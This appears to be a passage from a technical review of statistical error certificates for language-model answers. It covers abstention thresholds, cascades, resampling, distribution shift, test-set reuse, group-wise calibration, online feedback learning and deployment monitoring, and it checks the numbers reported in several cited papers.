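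The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which both wrote the answers and judged them, with a 20% target and δ = 0.05. Each dataset had 2,000 questions, half for calibration.

| Dataset | Wrong verdicts, own knowledge, no abstention | Wrong verdicts, always searching, no abstention | Coverage, own knowledge only | Coverage with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 29% | 16% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
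| PopQA | 56% | 12% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 42% | 24% | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 46% | 21% | 7% | 82% | 5% |

With search, the average error rate among returned verdicts was between 12% and 18%. Search helps largely because it makes the judge more accurate. On NQ-Open, it lowers the minimum abstention rate at a 20% error target from about 33% to about 1%. On PopQA, the judge with search is wrong 12% of the time, so it meets the target without abstaining.

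However, the uncorrected coverage with search comes from trying every pair of thresholds and keeping the passing pair with the highest coverage, without correcting for the number of pairs. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and also report a version that divides δ by the number of pairs, shown in the last column. Each threshold can take up to 1,000 values, so there may be a million pairs. On NQ-Open, the corrected system with search returns verdicts on 5% of questions, fewer than the 7% that the judge covers from its own knowledge.

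They argue that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds return almost the same verdicts, and that a valid method could reach coverage closer to the uncorrected figures. They may be right, but the average error rates don't show it. With a mean of 18% and a typical standard deviation of one or two points, some of the 100 splits probably exceeded 20%.

A coarser grid of thresholds would lower the bound. If a pair of thresholds returns 820 verdicts and 148 are wrong, the bound is about 20% with no correction, 26% with a correction for a million pairs, and 23% with a correction for 400 pairs (20 values of each threshold). The developer could also choose the pair on one half of the labels and test only that pair on the other half.

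It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the search results. As a control, Badshah and colleagues left the search results blank in the second step. On HotpotQA, coverage rose from 5% to 57% with the empty prompt and to 74% with real results. On TriviaQA the figures were 59%, 83% and 100%. More than half of the gain on each dataset therefore appeared without any evidence, although they conclude that the retrieved evidence explains the gains. The second prompt evidently improves the judge's uncertainty scores. Asking the judge to check its own verdict added only one or two points.

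Searching the web made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another. The second threshold lets the system abstain on these questions.

A joint certificate allows one step to exceed the target error rate if the other step's rate is low enough to compensate. If the first step returns 100 verdicts with 30 wrong and the second returns 400 with 40 wrong, the overall error rate is 14%, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 17%. The system meets a 20% target even though the first step's error rate is 30%. A developer who wants each step to meet the target needs a separate bound for each, with its own share of δ.

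### Escalating to a larger model

When a small model is uncertain about a question, a cascade sends the question to a larger model. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, test this on models that operate a computer. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the point to click. A click is correct if it lands inside the right element. The system samples ten clicks and measures how widely they spread over the screen. If the spread is small enough, it uses the small model's click. Otherwise, it sends the task to Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model.

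The certificate covers only the clicks the system accepts from the small model. Gemini's clicks have no threshold or bound, and the system never abstains. The table gives the error rate over all questions on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with screenshots of professional software.

| Small model | Alone | Cascade, 34% target | Cascade, 46% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 47.6% | 41.3% | 46.8% |
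| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 58.4% | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 59.2% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 53.1% | no passing threshold | 46.9% |

Gemini alone had an error rate of 46.7%, so three of the cascades did better than either of their models at the 34% target. This is possible because the small model can be more reliable than Gemini on the questions where its ten clicks agree.

For any of the cascades, though, an operator who took 34% to be the whole system's error rate would be off by at least seven percentage points. In the Holo1.5-7B cascade, if at most 34% of the small model's accepted clicks were wrong, then more than 41% of the escalated clicks must have been wrong. If the system escalated half of the questions, the error rate on those was at least 49%.

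To certify the whole system, the developer would have to run Gemini on the calibration questions too and count every error, whichever model made it. None of these cascades would then pass a 34% target. The developer would need to set a second threshold for Gemini's clicks and let the system abstain, as Badshah and colleagues do.

No threshold passes for GTA1-7B, the small model in the cascade. Wang, Fan and Wang describe this outcome as a fail-safe, because the developer learns before deployment that the target is infeasible. If the developer runs the cascade anyway and sends every question to Gemini, the guarantee on the small model's clicks still holds because it makes none, but 46.7% of the system's clicks are wrong. Rejecting every answer from the small model doesn't prevent all errors, as it would in an ordinary selective generator, because the cascade passes the questions to another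 model.

The same applies when a person receives the rejected questions. A certificate computed from the model's answers doesn't limit the person's error rate or workload. A team that receives 10,000 questions a day and plans for 80% coverage needs people to answer 2,000 of them. If no rule passes, it needs people to answer all 10,000.

### When resampling runs out of attempts

A system can also draw new answers from the same model until one clears the threshold. The developer has to decide what the system does if it runs out of draws first.

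Resampling until a draw clears the threshold changes the selective error rate. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 80% of draws clear the threshold, and 5% of those are wrong. On hard questions, only 5% of draws clear it, and 60% of those are wrong. With one draw per question, most returned answers are to easy questions, and the selective error rate is 8.2%. With up to 20 draws, the system also answers 64% of the hard questions, and the selective error rate rises to 26.5%. A certificate computed from single draws is therefore invalid for a system that resamples, and calibration has to include the whole resampling loop.

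In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) calibrate a system in which an external language model scores each claim in an answer between 0 and 1, and the product of these scores has to reach a threshold. Their method samples whole answers from the generating model's own distribution, restricted to those that reach the threshold. Earlier methods instead delete doubtful claims from a finished text, which can leave it incomplete.

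For some questions the model may have no answers that do. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add an abstention to the possible outputs and give it a small probability β before the restriction. It always clears the threshold and always counts as correct. If a fraction z of the model's answers clear the threshold, the system abstains with probability

β / (β + (1 − β)z)

With β = 0.05, the system abstains 6% of the time when 80% of answers clear the threshold, 51% when 5% do and 98% when 0.1% do. In the simplest implementation, it draws an abstention with probability β at each attempt and otherwise samples an answer. It stops when it draws an abstention or an answer that clears the threshold, which takes at most 20 attempts on average, however hard the question is.

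Building in abstention also ensures that some threshold passes if there are enough calibration questions, because a strict enough threshold makes the system abstain on every question. In the idealised version of the calibration, the developer adds 1 / (β(n + 1)) to the estimated error rate, where n is the number of calibration questions. With 1,000 questions, this adds two percentage points when β = 0.05 and ten points when β = 0.01, which would use up all of a 10% target. The guarantee limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, averaged over calibration sets, so a system can meet it by abstaining very often.

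Even with an average of 20 attempts, some runs can be very long, so a real system needs a limit on attempts. If it abstains at the limit, the guarantee still holds, because replacing a possibly wrong answer with an abstention can't add to the number of wrong answers. Returning one of the rejected answers instead would break the guarantee.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, suppose the system has no built-in abstention and a stricter threshold. On easy questions, 50% of draws clear the threshold, and 2% of those are wrong. On hard questions, only 1% clear it, and 40% of those are wrong. Suppose also that 80% of the rejected answers to hard questions are wrong. If the system makes up to 20 draws for each of 1,000 questions, about 409 questions run out of attempts, all of them hard.

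| After 20 failed attempts | Answered | Wrong | Wrong among all questions | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 591 | 46 | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| Return a rejected answer | 1,000 | 373 | 37.3% | 37.3% |

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem. If the system had returned rejected answers under the original, looser threshold, its error rate would have been about 36%, slightly lower than under the strict one, because fewer questions ran out of attempts. If the threshold is so strict that no answer clears it, the system returns a rejected answer to every question, and its error rate is the same as with no threshold.

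## Whether the guarantee survives deployment

An error certificate assumes that the questions are i.i.d., that the system has not changed, and that the calibration labels were not used to design the rule. The calculation doesn't show whether these assumptions hold.

### New mixtures and new kinds of question

Suppose a system's selective error rate is 2% on routine questions and 20% on unusual ones. If a share h of the returned answers concern unusual questions, the overall rate is

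R = 0.02(1 − h) + 0.20h = 0.02 + 0.18h

In calibration, the rule returns 900 answers to routine questions, of which 18 are wrong, and 100 answers to unusual questions, of which 20 are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.8%. With δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 5.0%, so the rule meets a 10% target. After launch, half of the returned answers are to unusual questions. If the error rate for each type of question stays the same, the overall error rate rises to 11%. The rule misses the target whenever unusual questions account for more than about 44% of returned answers.

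More calibration labels wouldn't have prevented this, because they would only have brought the bound closer to 3.8%. The failure budget covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for this either.

A drop in coverage can warn the operator that the mix of questions has changed, and measuring coverage doesn't require labels. If the rule answers 90% of routine questions and 45% of unusual ones, coverage falls from 82% to 60% when the share of unusual questions rises from about 18% to about 67%. But coverage stays high if the model is confidently wrong about the new questions.

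Salem and colleagues measured the effect of a milder shift on ARC Challenge, which has 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, with a 10% error target and δ = 0.05, then tested it on a mixture in which half the questions were hard. The test error exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 trials with Qwen3-4B, up from 11% without a shift, and in 32% with Llama-3.1-8B, up from 9%.

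The rates are already above 5% without a shift, probably because the procedure takes the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and because error rates vary by chance in test sets of about 586 questions. The increase under the shift is still large. Part of it could come from defining "hard" by the same score that the threshold uses, but when another model's score defined difficulty, the test error still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials across three models.

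A threshold calibrated only on easy questions did worse. With such a threshold, Qwen3-4B got 23.3% of its answers wrong on questions that another model found hard.

A shift in the other direction reduces coverage. With a threshold from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, Llama answered only 29% of ARC questions and the other two models answered none. Giving more weight to the MMLU-Pro examples that most resembled ARC raised Llama's coverage to 38%. This weighting doesn't assume that the mixture stays the same, but it does assume that the weights are accurate and that similar questions have similar error rates in both sets. New labels worked better when there were enough of them. Coverage was zero with 25 labelled ARC questions, 28% with 50 and 70% with 500. It had to be zero with 25 because no rule can pass at these settings with fewer than 29 answers.

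### A changed model or prompt

Changing the prompt can change how reliable an answer with a given score is. With its default prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 87% of ARC questions with a 7.3% error rate. When Salem and colleagues kept the threshold but asked the model to reason step by step, coverage fell to 67% and the error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the target. An operator watching only coverage might have thought the system had become more cautious. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7% and coverage to 36%. A third prompt, in formal academic language, had little effect.

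They also compressed the models by storing weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Average error rates stayed below 10%, but the threshold was recalibrated at each precision, so the experiment doesn't test whether a threshold set before compression still works afterward.

Recalibration avoids assuming that the old labels describe the new system, but the developer needs new labels after every change to the model, prompt or scoring method. If a company rents its model, an update by the provider can invalidate the certificate, so it makes sense to fix the model version and record it with the certificate.

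### Related questions counted as independent

Suppose a calibration set covers 20 topics with ten questions each, and the rule returns all 200 answers. On each topic, the model gets either all ten questions right or all ten wrong. At a 10% target and δ = 0.05, the binomial test allows up to 12 wrong answers among 200, so the rule passes if the model fails on at most one topic. If its true error rate is just above 10%, the chance of this is about

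0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 39%

The test was supposed to limit this chance to 5%.

Real topics are rarely this uniform. For milder cases, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per topic and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same topic. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 71 independent ones.

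The developer can keep one randomly chosen question per topic, though the 20 that remain here are too few to certify a 10% target. Alternatively, the developer can add up LEC's loss (1 − α for a wrong answer and −α for a right one) over the returned answers on each topic, then use a bound for averages, such as Hoeffding's, to test whether the expected total per topic is at most zero. Both remedies assume that topics, rather than questions, are independent, so the developer has to recognise which questions share a topic.

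Related questions can also concentrate errors after launch. If a news story leads thousands of people to ask a question that the model gets wrong, most of that day's answers could be wrong even though the long-run error rate meets the target.

### Reusing a certification set

After a failed test, a developer may read the wrong answers, change the prompt and test again on the same questions. In the extreme case, the developer blocks every question that the model got wrong. The system then makes no errors on the test set, but it is about as unreliable as before on new questions. A union bound doesn't correct for this, because the list of rules it covers must not depend on the labels.

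The harm from reusing a test set depends on what the developer learns from each test. Suppose a colleague keeps the labels and reports only whether each version passed, and the developer stops at the first pass. The developer then tests a tenth version only after nine failures, and the reports don't reveal which answers were wrong. The sequence of versions can therefore be treated as fixed in advance, so a union bound over ten versions is valid. At α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a version with no wrong answers then needs 51 returned answers to pass instead of 29.

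If the developer keeps testing after a pass, perhaps to look for higher coverage, the next version can depend on every earlier pass and failure. Ten tests could then involve any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 versions, which raises the required number of answers to 95.

If the labels stay hidden, the developer doesn't have to list every version before the first test, but the guarantee then assumes that the developer learns nothing else from the set. Once the developer has read individual answers, only new labels restore the guarantee. The same applies if the calibration questions enter the training data of a later model, which may then answer them from memory.

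### A threshold for each group

In the example of routine and unusual questions, the certificate was true for the calibration mixture, even though a tenth of the answers were to unusual questions and a fifth of those were wrong. Certifying each type separately would protect people who ask unusual questions. It would also protect against changes in the mixture, because if each type has an error rate of at most 10%, so does any mixture of them.

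Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a tree. The root contains all questions, its branches might be subjects, and the leaves might be difficulty levels within each subject. Their method, HG-CRC, works as follows:

1. Divide δ equally among the nodes of the tree.
2. For each leaf, find the loosest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. If there is none, the leaf has no threshold.
3. Set aside the calibration answers that the leaves would return, and calibrate each parent on the remaining ones. Continue up to the root.
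4. In deployment, compare the answer's score with the thresholds from leaf to root. Return the answer if it clears any of them, and otherwise abstain.

ARC has only one subject, so the tree has five nodes: the root, the subject (which contains the same questions as the root) and three difficulty levels. With δ = 0.05, each node gets 1% and needs at least 44 returned answers to pass. The method allows nodes with as few as 30 calibration examples, so some nodes may use up part of δ with no chance of passing.

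| Model | One threshold: coverage | One threshold: error rate | HG-CRC: coverage | HG-CRC: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

Coverage fell by 37 percentage points for Qwen. About 11 of these came from dividing δ, and the rest from calibrating the nodes separately.

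With a single threshold, the error rate for the worst-served difficulty level exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mixture. With HG-CRC, it exceeded 10% in 1% to 5% of trials. Most of this improvement comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until its coverage matched HG-CRC's, it protected the worst-served group about as well in five of six comparisons. But a developer wouldn't know in advance how far to tighten the threshold, whereas HG-CRC finds a suitable level automatically.

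The reported worst-group excess error was zero for HG-CRC and only 0.1 percentage points for the single threshold. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the single threshold's frequent failures on the worst-served difficulty level, so the groups in this measure were probably not the difficulty levels.

The theorem limits the error rate of each node's answers, which can differ from the error rate for each group. Suppose no threshold passes for hard questions, so all answers to them come from the root. The root returns 80 answers to medium questions, 2 of them wrong, and 20 answers to hard questions, 6 of them wrong. Its error rate is 8%, which meets the target, but 30% of the answers to hard questions are wrong. Using only the threshold for a question's own group, and abstaining when that group has no passing threshold, would prevent this.

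The guarantee also has two statistical problems. Each node searches 100 thresholds without a correction for multiple testing, and the version in the main experiments calibrates each parent node on the same labels used to set the thresholds below it. Using separate labels for each level fixes the second problem, but it reduced coverage on ARC by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

Using a separate threshold for each group removes the need to assume that the proportions of the groups stay fixed. In the test with more hard questions, separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced the share of trials above the target error rate from 47% to zero for Qwen and from 32% to zero for Llama, but only from 15% to 11% for Gemma. This method does assume that the system can identify each question's group and that the questions within a group don't change. It also requires more labels. With 20 separate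 groups, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, each group needs 57 labeled answers, all correct, for a total of 1,140.

### Questions chosen to produce errors

A certificate limits how common wrong answers are among answers to random questions, but people can search for questions that produce them. If a system answers 80% of questions and 4% of its answers are wrong, someone trying random questions will get a wrong answer after about 31 attempts on average, even without seeing any scores. They can then repeat that question or share it with others, and all of the resulting answers may be wrong while the certificate still holds for random questions. Group thresholds don't prevent this, because an attacker can choose questions within a group.

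A confidence threshold would block every wrong answer only if wrong answers always scored low. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) reports that scores based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, blocked only 18% to 31% of critical errors in high-stakes tests. In one example, GPT-4 confidently recommended cimetidine, an ulcer drug, for lung cancer. Nobody was searching for these errors, so a deliberate search would presumably find many more that pass the threshold.

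The paper's own score, which compares each token's probability under the model with its probability under a simpler baseline, blocked 96% of critical errors. But the calibration procedure, as printed, can't certify an error rate, because it computes the threshold from the scores alone, without using the target error rate or labels of right and wrong answers.

Calibrating on known attack questions gives a guarantee only for similar attacks, and attackers can look for new ones once the threshold changes. A guarantee against attackers who adapt has to hold for any sequence of questions.

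### Learning the threshold from user feedback

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, aim for such a guarantee by adjusting the threshold during deployment. Their method, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. In each round, it draws a threshold with probability proportional to its weight and returns the answer if the answer's score reaches that threshold. The user then marks the returned answer right or wrong. If the system abstains, it gets no feedback on whether the answer would have been right.

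Each outcome has a loss. The constant λ sets how much errors matter relative to coverage and is usually √T, where T is the number of rounds. The last column is for 30,000 rounds and a 10% target.

| Outcome | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer returned | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | (1 + λα) / (1 + λ) | 0.105 |
| Wrong answer returned | λ / (1 + λ) | 0.994 |

One reaction provides information about many thresholds. If the system returns an answer that scored 0.70, every threshold up to 0.70 would have returned it too and had the same loss. If it abstains, every threshold above the score would also have abstained. For all thresholds that would have made the same decision,

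new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss / (γ + p))

where p is the chance of drawing one of them. The constants η and γ are about 0.015 and 0.008 here.

Suppose there are only four thresholds, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with equal weights. The system draws 0.4 and returns an answer that scored 0.70, and the user marks it wrong. The weights of the first three thresholds fall by about 2%, and the fourth weight stays the same. Dividing by p, which is 0.75 here, compensates for the rounds in which the system draws the fourth threshold and learns nothing about the other three.

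The loss for abstaining doesn't depend on the user's reaction, so the system could calculate it for all the higher thresholds even when it returns an answer. ExAUL doesn't do this, and might learn faster if it did.

The guarantee comes from a bound on regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. One of the available thresholds is 1, which no score reaches, so a system using it would never answer. Let M be the number of returned answers and W the number of wrong ones. The two total losses are

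ExAUL: [(T − M)(1 + λα) + λW] / (1 + λ)

never answering: T(1 + λα) / (1 + λ)

The regret is at least the first minus the second. Rearranging gives

W − αM ≤ [M + (1 + λ) × regret] / λ

The left-hand side is the number of wrong answers beyond what the target allows. ExAUL's regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so the excess does too, and the excess per question shrinks towards zero. This holds even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing all earlier outcomes, as long as the attacker doesn't know which threshold the system will draw next.

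The bound is loose over realistic periods, though. With 30,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and 50% coverage, it allows about 14 percentage points of excess error, so a 10% target guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 24%. Reducing the excess to one point would take about six million rounds.

The losses also favour stricter thresholds than the target requires. Returning an answer lowers the expected loss only if its chance of being wrong is below α + 1/λ, or 10.6% here. This can greatly reduce coverage, as in the earlier example of a limit on every answer's chance of error.

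Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on streams of 60,000 questions that mixed TriviaQA with Natural Questions, which is harder. The target was 10%.

| Share from Natural Questions | Error rate, GPT-5.4 | Error rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The results above 10% are consistent with the theorem, which allows about 15% here even at full coverage. Across these streams, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. ExAUL therefore doesn't solve the problem of badly served groups.

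In another test, a language model played a user who could see the system's past decisions and tried to raise its error rate. The simulated user first asked hard questions, and the system abstained more often. It then mixed hard questions on which the answering model was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. ExAUL kept the error rate below the 20% target over 15,000 rounds. This is encouraging, but a test with one simulated attacker is weak evidence about how much a determined person could raise the error rate.

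ExAUL does not assume that questions are i.i.d. or that the model stays the same, but it does assume that the user correctly marks every returned answer. In the main experiments, the feedback came from a language model that could see the reference answer. In a separate check, this model agreed with human annotators on about 92% of answers. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to judge it, and an attacker could deliberately mark wrong answers as right. The guarantee also limits errors only on average over the whole period. It sets no limit for any particular week, and users receive the mistakes that the system makes while learning.

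### Checking the error rate during deployment

An operator can keep a certified rule and regularly check a random sample of its recent answers. An ordinary bound is not enough for repeated checks, because with δ = 0.05, up to 50 of 1,000 daily bounds could be false on average, and the operator wouldn't know which ones.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. They give the check at time step t a failure probability of

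δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

These shares add up to δ however long the system runs, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. This is a union bound over an endless list of checks. (Akter and colleagues also describe a bound as valid at any time, but theirs concerns the tokens within one answer.)

At each step, the method draws a random sample from the last 1,024 examples, obtains labels and computes an upper bound on the error rate in that window. If the bound is above the target, the system abstains or hands questions to a person, and the operator returns to an earlier version or retrains the model. For a system that abstains, the method bounds the error rate among returned answers by dividing an upper bound on the share of all questions answered wrongly by a lower bound on coverage. The operator already knows which answers the system returned, so it seems simpler to sample only from those and bound their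 error rate directly.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the method on three streams of images, with a target error rate of 20%. The error rate exceeded the target at 0, 1 and 0 time steps, compared with 7, 11 and 8 for the same controller without the bound. However, these results don't seem to match the printed formula. The stated settings allow at most 64 labels at a time, and with 64 labels the margin for sampling error alone is at least 30 percentage points, so no check of that size could show that the error rate was below 20%. A Clopper–Pearson bound with the same δₜ would be much more practical. If the sample contained no errors, it would need 16 labels at the first step and 78 at the thousandth.

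Even a valid bound describes the recent past. Suppose the earlier system, with error rates of 2% on ordinary questions and 20% on unusual ones, begins to answer only unusual questions. The error rate in a window of 1,024 returned answers then reaches 10% after about 455 new answers, of which about 91 are wrong. The margin for sampling error would trigger the fallback somewhat earlier, while waiting for labels would delay it.

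Monitoring needs far fewer labels than ExAUL, and each of its bounds applies to a recent period instead of the whole deployment. It drops the assumption that deployment resembles the original calibration set, but relying on the latest bound still means assuming that the next questions resemble the recent ones. It also requires random samples and accurate labels for as long as the system runs. User complaints can't replace random samples because people notice some errors more easily than others. Monitoring also doesn't stop an attacker who sends ordinary questions until the latest check passes and then switches to questions the system gets wrong.
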